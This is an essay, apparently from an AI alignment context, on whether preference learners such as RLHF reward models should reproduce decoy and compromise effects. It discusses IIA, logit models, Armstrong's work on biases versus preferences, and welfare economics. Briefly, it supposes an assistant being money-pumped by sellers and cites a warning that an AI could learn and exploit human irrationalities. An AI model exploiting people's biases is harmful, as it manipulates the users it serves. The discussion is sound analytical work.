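# Should preference learners reproduce decoy and compromise effects in human choice?

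## Decoy, compromise and similarity effects, and what preference learners assume

A context effect is a change in how people choose between two options, caused by the other options available. Someone torn between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one may choose the cheap one once a third beer appears on the shelf, even if hardly anyone buys the third. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied these effects for half a century, largely because the simplest mathematical models of choice rule them out.

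Many AI systems now use those same models. A preference learner is any system that infers what people want from their choices, rankings or ratings. It usually gives each option a single score that stays the same whatever other options are available. Human choices do not always fit that assumption, so anyone who builds a preference learner has to decide how to handle the ones that do not.

### Where the third option sits

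Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave business students choices between products with two attributes, such as six-packs of beer described by price and a quality rating out of 100. Suppose beer A costs $2.60 and is rated 70, while beer B costs $1.80 and is rated 50. A has the higher rating, but B is cheaper. The options a person sees together are called the choice set, or menu.

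A third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40 costs as much as B and is worse, so nobody has a reason to choose it over B. It is still cheaper than A, though. The attraction effect, popularly called the decoy effect, is the finding that more people choose B when this third beer is added to the menu. B is then the target (the option the addition should help), A is the competitor, and the third beer is the decoy. A decoy can also help A. For example, a beer at $3.00 with a rating of 70 is as good as A but costs more, and its quality is still higher than B's.

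Both of these are range decoys, which are worse than the target on its weak attribute and so widen the range of that attribute. With a 40-rated beer on the menu, quality ratings span 30 points, which may make A's 20-point lead over B look smaller. A frequency decoy is worse on the target's strong attribute instead (for B, a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50), and a range-frequency decoy is worse on both.

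Whether a decoy is worse than one option but not the other depends on how people compare them. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) illustrate this in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* with a task in which people pick the largest rectangle. Suppose the target is 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is as wide as the target but shorter, while it is wider than the competitor. But anyone who judges by area compares 40 with 50 both times and sees the decoy as the smallest shape. Rath and colleagues therefore define the decoy by behaviour, as a shape that people almost never choose over the target but choose about half the time over the competitor.

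The compromise effect doesn't require an inferior option. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted it from the idea that people who are unsure of their tastes pick whatever is easiest to justify, and a middle option is easy to justify. Suppose we add a beer that costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90. It exceeds A in price and rating by the same amounts that A exceeds B, so A becomes the middle option. Simonson's only firm prediction was that A would gain relative to B. A's total share could rise or fall, because the new beer also competes with A.

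In the similarity effect, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, the new option is nearly a copy of an existing one. A beer at $1.75 with a rating of 49 is slightly cheaper and slightly worse than B. It takes its buyers mainly from B, so A gains relative to B. A new beer close to B can therefore help B if B is clearly better, or hurt B if the two are merely similar.

### Two rules, and an example that breaks both

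Suppose A and B split the market evenly when they are the only options, and adding either decoy changes the shares as follows.

| Menu | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | – |
| A, B and a decoy near B | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| A, B and a decoy near A | 58% | 40% | 2% |

The numbers are invented but realistic. In the first laboratory results, from Huber and colleagues, a decoy raised the target's share by about nine points on average and drew about 2% of choices itself.

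Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Write P(x | S) for the probability that a person picks x from menu S. Then for any two options x and y, and any two menus S and T that contain both,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

In the example, the odds of choosing A over B are 50/50, or 1, when only those two are offered. A decoy near B lowers the odds to 40/58, about 0.69, and a decoy near A raises them to 58/40, or 1.45, so IIA fails in both cases.

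Regularity is a weaker rule: adding an option never raises the share of an option already there. For any x in S and any newcomer z,

P(x | S with z added) ≤ P(x | S).

A's fall from 50% to 40% is consistent with this rule, but B's rise from 50% to 58% violates it, as does A's rise when the decoy is near A. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on which products a shop should carry, notes that many researchers regard regularity as the weakest form of rational choice and that most standard choice models obey it.

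IIA implies regularity. If the odds between the old options stay fixed, a new option must draw from them in proportion to their shares, so no old option can gain. For example, if A and B start at 50% each and the new option gets 2% of the choices, A and B fall to 49% each. Any violation of regularity therefore violates IIA, but the reverse does not hold. "IIA" has several meanings in the literature. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) write that neither rule implies the other, because their version of IIA concerns only the order of the options, not their exact odds.

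### What a mixed population can and cannot do

Choice data usually pool many people, and pooling alone can break IIA. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a system guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of the people want "dog" and half want "cat", so the pair splits evenly. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", while the cat lovers, who see no difference between the two words, split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The shares become one half for "dog" and one quarter each for "cat" and "feline". The odds of "dog" against "cat" have doubled, although nobody's preferences have changed. Under IIA, the three words would have equal scores and each would get a third, even though half of the people still want "dog".

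Pooling different people's choices causes problems even when every menu is a pair. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses figures from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If the snacks lay on one scale of value, KitKat would be further above Fruit Snacks than above M&M's, so people would choose it over Fruit Snacks more than 84% of the time. Yet a mix of four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, reproduces all three figures exactly. The largest group, at 58% of people, ranks KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, and most of the other people rank Fruit Snacks first.

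No such mixture can break regularity. When an option is added to the menu, a person with a fixed ranking switches to it if it is their new favourite and otherwise stays put. Nobody moves from one old option to another, so the number of people choosing any old option can only fall or stay the same. The argument also holds for people who choose partly at random, as long as each of them obeys regularity, because if no individual's probability of choosing an old option rises, the average probability cannot rise either. It does require the same mix of people to see each menu, which random assignment provides, up to sampling error. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, place this result within the wider class of random utility models. In these models, each option's value may vary from person to person or from moment to moment, but the pattern of variation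 does not depend on the menu. All such models obey regularity.

B's eight extra points therefore matter more than the change in the odds. In pooled data, differing tastes may shift the odds, and only a rise in the target's own share shows that at least some individuals choose differently because of the menu. One mechanism is attention. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) describes how a new option changes what people notice, and so can make them more likely to pick an option that was already there.

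Many recent experiments omit the two-option menu and compare two menus of three options. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) illustrates this design with cars that differ in price and fuel economy. Fixed tastes can't explain the running example under this design either. Since 58% of people choose A with one decoy present and 58% choose B with the other, fixed tastes would require at least 58% to prefer A to B and at least 58% to prefer B to A, which adds up to more than 100%. The test works because so few people choose the decoys. When the added options are popular, as in most compromise designs, the sum can stay below 100% and the result is ambiguous again.

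Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, count all three effects as evidence against regularity. That seems too strong, because Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the similarity and compromise effects, as first defined, are compatible with random utility, and that only the original attraction effect is not. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a well-known case in which choices between a cheap and a medium camera split evenly. When an expensive model was added, the medium one kept about half of the choices and the other two took about a quarter each. The odds of choosing medium over cheap doubled, so IIA fails, but the medium camera's own share did not rise. Fixed tastes could explain this only if everyone who chose the expensive camera ranked the cheap one second and the medium one last, which is possible but odd. So the compromise effect can still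 be good evidence that people respond to the menu, but this depends on an assumption about which tastes are plausible.

### How a preference learner works

The standard recipe starts with comparisons. People see two or more options, perhaps two answers from a chatbot, and mark the one they prefer. The learner then looks for scores that make those choices likely. Its link between scores and choices is usually the logit choice model, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its score r:

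P(x | S) = exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r(y)) over every y in S).

With two options, the logit model is the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of choosing x over y depends only on r(x) − r(y). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if x scores 1 higher, it is about 73%. In a menu of any size, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y is exp(r(x) − r(y)). This ratio doesn't depend on the other options, so IIA holds automatically.

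In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. According to Xu and colleagues, developers first fit the reward model by making the choices in the data as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

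No single pair of scores lets this learner fit all three menus of the running example. The menu with only A and B requires r(B) − r(A) = 0. The menu with a decoy near B requires the difference to be the logarithm of 58/40, about 0.37, and the menu with a decoy near A requires −0.37. With equal amounts of data from each menu, the best fit gives A and B the same score. Whenever a decoy is present, it predicts 49% for A, 49% for B and 2% for the decoy, which is nine points off for both main options. The learned preference also depends on which menus the data include. With data only from the menu with a decoy near B, the fit looks perfect, but the learner scores B above A and predicts that B will win 59% of the choices when the two are alone.

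Much of RLHF collects only pairwise comparisons, which keeps a third option out of each choice, but a single scale of value still fails to describe people's choices. Huber and colleagues noticed this problem in 1982. Nearly everyone picks B over its decoy, so the decoy must be very far below B on the scale. A and B are level, so the decoy must also be very far below A. Yet some people offered only A and the decoy choose the decoy because it is cheaper.

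A learner can instead score each option together with its menu. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) trains neural networks to do this. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) presents a model of choice probabilities that can fit outright preference reversals, and *DeepHalo* (2026) splits each score into a base value and added terms for the effect of the other options. In the running example, such a split fits the choices in all three menus if A and B have a base score of 0, each decoy has a base score of about −3, and the target's score rises by 0.37 whenever its own decoy is present.

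### Predicting, valuing and acting

Fitting the data this way doesn't establish what the extra 0.37 represents. It might be part of B's worth to the chooser, or a quirk that the designer should record and then set aside. People often confuse three separate questions here because an ordinary reward model uses the same number for all of them.

One question is whether the learner should predict the effect. It should if a shop is using it to decide how much of B to stock, because 58% of customers will buy B and a forecast of 49% would be too low.

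It is harder to say whether the effect is part of what people value. The beer in the bottle is the same with or without the decoy, which suggests that it is not. But some values do depend on the menu. Huber and colleagues repeat two cases from earlier work. In one, a woman in a small town likes a hat less if the shop has a second one that a neighbour could buy. In the other, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes willing to order it once a more expensive one is added. Both cases break regularity, though neither person is confused. There may also be no settled value for the learner to find. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, contrast someone choosing among familiar neighbourhood restaurants with someone in an unfamiliar part of town. The first can draw on a stable preference, but the second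 has a constructed preference, formed while answering the question and influenced by the options available for comparison.

If an assistant reproduced these effects when buying on someone's behalf, shops could influence its purchases by choosing what to stock. It would buy beer B when the shelf held B's decoy, and beer A when the shelf held A's. Huber and colleagues imagine a store doing this to human shoppers. The store sells jackets at $100 and $150, then adds a third at $250. The new jacket does not sell, but the $150 one starts to.

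The answers can differ. An assistant might predict the effect in order to cancel it. A system that imitates human choices would reproduce the effect without any account of what people value. Someone could also believe that people enjoy B more beside its decoy, but still want the assistant to ignore the decoy because a seller put it there.

There are four views of how a preference learner should treat context effects. The first is that they are errors, which the learner should model so that it can remove them and recover the person's underlying preferences. The second is that they are part of how people prefer things, so a learner that leaves them out gets those preferences wrong. The third, which draws on *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, is that the shift is a sensible inference by people who are unsure what the options are worth and learn something from how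 each compares with the decoy. The fourth is that a choice that changes with the menu is a sign that the person has not decided between the options, so the learner should ask again before it gives either one a higher score.

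## The view that learners should correct for the effects

If every shopper in the running example visited both a shelf with B's decoy and a shelf with A's, at least 16% of them would buy B from the first and A from the second. Suppose Dana is one of them. The two beers have the same prices, ratings and contents on both shelves, so if Dana has any settled opinion about which is better for her, one of her purchases went against it. Supporters of correction think she does have such an opinion, at least roughly, and that a decoy led her to buy against it. They think a learner should estimate the decoy's effect and subtract it before inferring what she wants.

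### Consistency and steering

A preference is useful to a learner because it carries over to new situations. Suppose an assistant knows only that Dana buys B when the shop also stocks a 40-rated beer, and A when it also stocks a $3.00 beer. The assistant would have little basis for deciding what to buy for Dana at a shop that stocks neither decoy.

Another argument rests on what "prefer" means. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything they think bears on the options' value. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss this definition at length in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, although they reject the use that economists make of it. If Dana ranks B above A in this sense, she cannot also rank A above B unless she thinks that a bottle she leaves on the shelf affects how good the other two are,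 and it is hard to see why she would think that.

The other main argument is that sellers could steer an assistant that reproduces these effects. Suppose the assistant has bought B for Dana, and a shop will exchange either beer for the other at the listed prices plus a five-cent fee. The shop puts out A's decoy, and the assistant, copying what Dana would do, swaps B for A. The shop then replaces A's decoy with B's, and the assistant swaps back. Dana now has the beer she started with and ten cents less, and the shop can repeat this as often as it likes. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. An assistant with a fixed ranking of the two beers would pay to swap in one direction at most.

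This is a good argument for giving the assistant a steady policy, but it doesn't show that Dana has a steady preference. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never trades anything is also immune to money pumps, even though no ranking of goods would produce that behaviour.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system that learns from human behaviour may mistake an irrationality for a value and then optimise for it. In Dana's case, it might conclude that she likes having a worse beer beside hers, and arrange for one. They also warn that a system that learns people's irrationalities can exploit them. In a short post about the paper, *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) says that it is better for AI systems to learn preferences labelled as preferences than to learn biases,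 even if the biases are correctly labelled. This complicates the correcting view, because a learner has to estimate the decoy's influence to remove it, and a seller could use the same estimate to decide which decoys to stock.

### Armstrong's three chocolate sales

A learner also needs a reason to call the decoy's influence an error. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, addresses this problem in *Three anchorings*. He had already argued that behaviour alone cannot separate people's values from their biases, so a learner needs a further assumption. He looks for one by comparing three ways the price of chocolate might change.

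First, a buyer thinks of the last two digits of their social security number, says whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and then names the price they would pay. The digits influence that price, which is an example of anchoring. Second, one seller is ordinarily polite and another is very rude, and Armstrong expects people to pay the rude one less. Third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other is disgusting.

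In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price. Almost everyone would call the influence of the digits a bias and that of taste a preference, but people would disagree about the rude seller. Armstrong proposes using these shared judgments to distinguish biases from preferences. People model their own minds and other people's, and since they mostly agree on what counts as irrational, he infers that their models are similar.

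A decoy seems most similar to the social security number. If someone told Dana that she bought B because the shop had put a worse beer next to it, she probably wouldn't say she likes to choose beer that way. This is a guess, but experiments on whether people revise such choices can test it.

The compromise effect is more like the rude seller. Once the menu includes the $3.40 beer, A is the middle option, and Dana may say that she bought it because she avoids extremes. Many people would accept that as a reason, and some follow the same rule when they order wine. Others would say that A is the same beer as before and no more moderate. They disagree about whether an option's position on the menu can be a reason to choose it at all, and asking more people is unlikely to settle that.

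In his follow-up post, *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong tries to locate the difference between biases and preferences inside the person. He imagines a simplified human with two parts, a modeller that picks out the features that matter and an assessor that receives them and returns a price. Before naming a price for a chocolate bar, this agent watches a film clip. In one version, a wheel in the clip lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, the clip reveals whether the bar contains nuts. Either way, the agent offers £1 or £3, depending on what it saw. The modeller passes on the information about nuts, so Armstrong counts its effect as a preference. The number from the wheel reaches the assessor by another route, so he counts its effect as a bias. He then describes a second agent that behaves identically but whose modeller passes on the number and leaves out the nuts. For that agent, he counts the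 number's effect as a preference and the nuts' effect as a bias, though he would not call the agent human.

This test and the test of shared judgment can give different results. If Dana chooses what is easiest to justify, as Simonson proposed, she may think "B clearly beats that third beer, so B is a safe choice", which makes the decoy one of the features that her own model passes on. Its effect would then be a preference by the standard of *Anchoring vs Taste*, even if most people, including Dana, would call it a mistake if they heard it described.

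Armstrong later doubted that "bias" names one kind of thing. In *What are biases, anyway*, he lists some biases that change how much weight people give a consideration and others that change how they predict consequences. He suggests that anchoring could be either a preference or a flaw in how people estimate quantities. He also notes that many theories define a person's ideal preferences as those left after removing biases, so it would be circular for them to define a bias as a departure from those preferences.

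Even if everyone agrees that something is a mistake, they may not know the right answer. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said whether they would sell it for those sums. The median valuation was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Few people would defend a gap that large, but the gap doesn't show whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low. Similarly, Dana may agree that decoys should not affect her and still not know which of her two purchases was the wrong one.

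### Subtracting the decoy

A model of the error can sometimes supply the missing answer. Suppose the log-odds of choosing B over A are the sum of a value gap and a decoy term:

log(P(B) / P(A)) = v + δs.

Here v is r(B) − r(A), the difference in what the two beers are worth to the chooser, and δ is the strength of the decoy effect. The variable s is 1 when B's decoy is present, −1 when A's is, and 0 when there is no decoy. The log-odds on the two decoy menus in the running example are 0.37 and −0.37, so v + δ = 0.37 and v − δ = −0.37. Adding the equations gives v = 0, and subtracting them gives δ = 0.37. An assistant would act only on v, and since the two beers are worth the same to the chooser, it might buy the cheaper one or ask.

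Correction can also reverse which option the learner scores higher. Suppose instead that B gets 52% and A 46% when B's decoy is present, while B gets 34% and A 64% when A's decoy is. The log-odds are 0.12 and −0.63, so v is about −0.25 and δ about 0.38. A learner trained only on the first menu would score B higher, but the corrected learner scores A higher and predicts that people would choose A over B about 56% of the time.

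The calculation assumes that both decoys have equally strong effects. If their strengths differ, the two decoy menus give two equations for three unknowns (the value gap and the two strengths), and a value gap of 0.1 fits the running example as well as a gap of 0. The two-option menu gives a third equation, but only if we assume that choices from it are undistorted.

Pooled data can also hide differences between shoppers. The shares in the running example would be the same if 40% of shoppers always bought A, 40% always bought B, 18% bought whichever beer the decoy favored, and 2% bought the decoys, provided that the last two groups split evenly between A and B when there was no decoy. The corrected gap of 0 would then be wrong for the 80% who always bought the same beer. A learner that acts for individuals has to estimate v from each person's own choices, and few people buy the same two beers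 often enough, from enough different shelves, to make that easy.

Economists have proposed the same kind of correction for medical decisions. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model that includes known distortions, such as giving extra weight to losses. The doctor then sets those distortions to neutral values, which corresponds to setting δ to zero for Dana, and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

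### Setting some choices aside

Welfare economists, who study whether policies make people better off, face this problem whenever they judge that by people's choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a method that does not assume any hidden ranking. Under their rule, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. The rule does not rank A and B for Dana, because she has bought each when the other was available. It does rank B above its decoy, as long as she never buys the decoy when B is available.

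Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, however inconsistent the person's choices are, and that a planner who follows their method is safe from money pumps. Their rule therefore protects against one kind of steering without requiring anyone to decide which beer Dana really prefers, but it often leaves options unranked.

Having no verdict between A and B is different from judging them tied. If they are tied, so that v is exactly 0, taking ten cents off the price of A should make it the better purchase. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, there is still no verdict after the discount as long as Dana would buy B from a shelf with B's decoy. That may be closer to how people feel about two very different options, since a small discount rarely settles a hard choice.

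An economist can rank more options by setting some choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel would drop a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, perhaps through inattention, faulty memory or a wrong forecast. In one of their examples, a person picks x when someone describes both options aloud, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the choice of x is the better guide. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under suspect conditions like these and conflicts with choices made under better ones.

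This works less well for decoys. Dana may understand all three prices and ratings perfectly, in which case there is nothing to set aside. When attention matters, the decoy may even help. If Dana had overlooked B on a crowded shelf until its decoy made her notice it, the suspect choice would be the one she made without the decoy.

Bernheim and Rangel consider other rules for setting choices aside and find problems with each. Keeping only choices between two options, which are simple, can still leave a cycle, since someone may choose a over b, b over c and c over a. Following whatever the person does most often depends on how one counts situations, and the person may think most clearly in a rare one. Keeping only a consistent subset of choices doesn't settle which choices to keep, because any subset is consistent if it is small enough. Dana's purchases, for example, may be consistent across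 all the shelves with B's decoy and also across all those with A's.

### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues object to trying to recover the preferences people would have if they reasoned correctly, an approach they call preference purification. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has described the mental process by which the inner agent would arrive at complete and consistent preferences, though psychologists have described many of the shell's supposed faults.

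They illustrate this with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, he can take it, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning.

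The same could be true of Dana. A is 20 rating points better than B and costs 80 cents more, and no calculation shows whether the extra quality is worth the money to her. If her tastes leave the question open, the decoy may settle it without overriding a preference. The objection does not rule out hidden preferences in every case. Infante and colleagues accept that people who want cheap energy make a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more for the same supply, but those options can be ranked objectively by price. B and its decoy can also be ranked objectively, whereas A and B cannot.

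Hausman (2016) replies to the critique in *On the Econ within*. He distinguishes three charges and questions each of them: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences.

A defender of correction could define Dana's corrected preference without assuming an inner agent, as the consistent ranking that fits the rest of her attitudes with the fewest changes. Suppose she has set herself a limit of $2 per beer, usually keeps to it, and regretted buying A. Her purchase of A then conflicts with her other attitudes, so the corrected ranking puts B first. But if nothing else in her life favours either beer, ranking either one first requires overruling one purchase, and this method cannot decide between them.

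Infante and colleagues offer a more modest alternative, which they call regularisation. An economist who models where unemployed people live has to assign each person one home, even though some people have two and others have none. The classification is partly arbitrary but necessary for the model, and nobody believes that it uncovers a person's true home. A learner could correct for decoys in the same way. Its designers would say that an assistant has to buy something and that whoever stocks the shelves should not be able to manipulate its choice. They would not claim to have discovered what Dana wanted all along. This version of the correcting view survives the critique, but it gives up the claim that made the view attractive, that the corrected score is what the person really values.

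### Which menu is neutral?

Both the ambitious and the modest versions of correction need a neutral menu to correct towards. The calculation above assumed that the menu with only A and B was free of distortion, but that assumption does not follow from the choices. The table shows the result of treating a different menu as neutral.

| Neutral menu | Value gap, B minus A | Distortion with A and B only | Distortion with B's decoy | Distortion with A's decoy |
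|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0 | 0 | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| A, B and B's decoy | +0.37 | −0.37 | 0 | −0.74 |
| A, B and A's decoy | −0.37 | +0.37 | +0.74 | 0 |

In every row, the value gap and the distortion add up to the observed log-odds, so all three accounts fit the choices equally well. They differ in whether B is better than A, worse or equally good.

The menu with only A and B is a context like any other, although it is the most natural candidate for a neutral one because it contains only the options in question. When Dana sees only two beers, she can judge each only against the other, and a 20-point difference in quality spans the whole range on offer.

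Averaging over menus avoids having to pick one, but the result depends on which menus go into the average. If two-thirds of the shelves had B's decoy and one-third had A's, the average log-odds would favour B by 0.12. A shop could raise that figure by stocking B's decoy more often, which is the kind of steering that correction was meant to prevent.

A designer could block this by giving each decoy and its mirror image equal weight, as the calculation for the running example did. That works if the two shift choices by the same amount, which is difficult to know in advance. For the compromise effect, the mirror image of the $3.40 beer rated 90 would be a $1.00 beer rated 30, which makes B the middle option instead of A. Even though the prices and ratings are symmetric, the cheap beer may not help B as much as the expensive one helps A. A shelf with all four beers would put both A and B between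 the extremes, and could also reasonably be considered neutral. If people split differently there than they do between A and B alone, a designer who wants to correct for the effects needs some further reason to trust the choices from one shelf over those from the other.

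## The view that learners should reproduce the effects

Designers could stop looking for a neutral shelf if none exists. On the view that learners should reproduce context effects, Dana wants beer B at one shelf and beer A at the other, and neither purchase is a mistake. A learner should learn what she wants in each setting instead of giving each beer a single score.

### The last apple and the frog's legs

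The best examples for this view involve values that refer to the menu itself. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells one from the economist Amartya Sen. A tray with several pears and one apple reaches a party guest. He takes a pear, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. As a choice between an apple and a pear, this breaks both IIA and regularity, since the extra apple raises his chance of taking an apple from zero to one. Yet he isn't confused, since he likes apples but doesn't want to be rude.

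In another example, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 work, a waiter offers a diner steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. The diner wants neither, but he changes his order to steak. He likes a good steak best, expects an ordinary restaurant to ruin it, and knows from experience that only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs.

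Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that nobody can state the guest's rule without mentioning what else is on the tray, whereas the diner's standard, a well-cooked steak, doesn't depend on the menu. He uses the menu only to judge the kitchen. A learner that recorded "prefers steak when there are frog's legs" would predict tonight's order correctly. If the same kitchen ran out of frog's legs tomorrow, the learner would get the order wrong, because the diner now knows that the cooking is good and would still order steak.

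Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Dana's switch from B to A therefore does not prove that she made an error, since the polite guest's choices have the same pattern, but it doesn't show that she has a good reason either.

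A designer could turn every such switch into a preference by redescribing the options. "B beside its own decoy" and "B beside A's decoy" would be two different goods, each with its own score. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that this always works. It achieves very little, though, because no set of choices can be inconsistent once the description of each option includes its whole menu. The scores also wouldn't carry over to a new menu.

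They prefer to distinguish menus only by features that matter to the chooser. For the guest, taking the only apple from a tray with ten pears is the same act as taking it from a tray with six, but taking one of two apples is a different act. Someone has to supply these features, because their framework does not derive them from the choices.

### Which features carry over to a decoy

For Dana, the relevant feature would be that B beats something else on the shelf, and it is hard to see why she would value that. The guest leaves the last apple for someone else, could explain his rule without embarrassment, and would be pleased to find a second apple on the tray. Dana's choice of a beer that is better than its neighbour doesn't affect anyone else, and she probably wouldn't cross the street to a shop because it also stocked a worse beer. Some people enjoy a purchase more when it looks like a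 bargain, and for them a learner should count the comparison as part of what they want.

The diner is a closer parallel if Dana learns something about the beers from the decoy. She should then stay with B after the decoy is removed, just as the diner would stay with steak. If she goes back to A as soon as the decoy is gone, she probably learned nothing lasting from it.

The compromise effect has more in common with the last apple. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, mention another of Sen's guests, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy. This guest cares about a slice's rank among those on offer. Likewise, if Dana buys A, the middle beer, to avoid seeming stingy or extravagant to her friends, she cares partly about A's position on the menu.

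Kalai and colleagues also propose a test that uses only a person's choices. They count the fewest fixed rankings the person would have to switch between to make those choices. The diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. An explanation that needs more rankings explains less, because N − 1 rankings can reproduce any pattern of choices among N options.

Decoy effects do badly on this test. Suppose a shop sells ten beers, puts out one beer's decoy each day, and Dana always buys the beer with the decoy. Explaining her choices takes at least ten rankings, each with a different beer on top. But always picking the middle option does badly too, requiring nearly N − 1 rankings when the number of options, N, is large. Kalai and colleagues concede that a better explanation in that case may be that the person is trying to balance two opposed considerations.

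### A bargain between two parts of a person

The post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* develops a similar idea by treating a person as a negotiation between parts. Suppose someone's introverted part ranks a night alone first, a walk with a friend second and a dinner party last, while the extroverted part has the opposite ranking. If the only options are the walk and the party, the parts disagree, and the person goes to the party if the extroverted part is slightly stronger. If a night alone is also possible, the party gives the extroverted part its first choice and the introverted part its last, while the walk is the second choice of both. The person then switches to the walk as a fair compromise, although neither part has changed its ranking.

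In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) study an exact rule that behaves this way. Each part scores an option by counting how many options on the menu that part ranks below it. The person then chooses the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest.

| Option | Introvert, two options | Extrovert, two options | Introvert, three options | Extrovert, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
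| Walk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Party | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Night alone | – | – | 2 | 0 |

With two options, each option's lower score is 0, and the stronger extrovert can break the tie. With three options, the walk's lower score is 1 and the others' is still 0, so the walk wins.

The rule also works for beer if one part of Dana cares about price and the other about quality. When the shop adds the $3.40 beer, the rule produces the compromise effect by selecting A, the only beer that is cheaper than one alternative and better than another. When the shop adds the 40-rated decoy instead, only B meets that condition, since it is cheaper than A and better than the decoy, so the rule selects B and produces the attraction effect. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that the choices of someone who follows the rule reveal both rankings, except for which ranking belongs to which part and the order of some options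 that never affect the outcome. A learner could therefore reproduce both effects with two stable rankings, without a score that shifts with the menu.

Whether the bargain is fair is a further question. Fairness between people can depend on what each could have had. Luce and Raiffa imagine an arbitrator who settles a dispute by comparing how far each side falls short of its best available outcome. Suppose one side's best outcomes become unavailable, so that the old settlement is now the best that side can get, while the other side still makes a sacrifice. The arbitrator then moves the settlement towards the other side. Similarly, adding the night alone increases what the introvert gives up by going to the party, and adding the $3.40 beer increases what the quality-minded part of Dana gives up by accepting B.

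Adding the 40-rated beer as a decoy changes neither the lowest price on the shelf ($1.80) nor the highest rating (70), so each part of Dana gives up as much as before. The counting rule favours B only because B now beats the decoy on quality. Beating a bad beer that nobody wanted is a poor reason to think that the quality-minded part has a better deal. The bargaining account therefore gives a reason to respect the compromise effect, but it describes the attraction effect without justifying it.

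### Who decides what counts as an error?

A preference may be genuine even if nobody can justify it. In *Human errors, human values*, Phil Goetz argues that people have no general way to tell values from errors. Many people want criminals punished even if a painless and cheaper method would prevent the same crimes. Most of his readers had called this an error, because the wish to punish may have evolved to reduce crime, and we can now pursue that goal more effectively by reasoning about it. If that argument is good, the desire for sex is also an error, because it evolved for reproduction, which people can pursue more efficiently than by going out to bars. Goetz concludes that there is no point in trying to build AI systems that encode human values until someone has a procedure for telling those values from errors.

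Goetz's longer essay, *Ethics is not geometry*, denies that behaviour can supply a standard for separating preferences from errors. Suppose we record Fred's preferences in an interview and then find that he consistently departs from them. He may be biased, or his habits may express a preference that the interview missed. Goetz retells a story about a psychology professor who paced as he lectured. His students looked interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right, and by the end of the semester he gave the whole lecture from the left corner without noticing. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor preferred the corner, preferred attentive students, or had a bias. We feel that there is one because we judge such cases by values we already hold, which is circular. On this argument, any standard for subtracting errors from Dana's choices is itself a human judgment.

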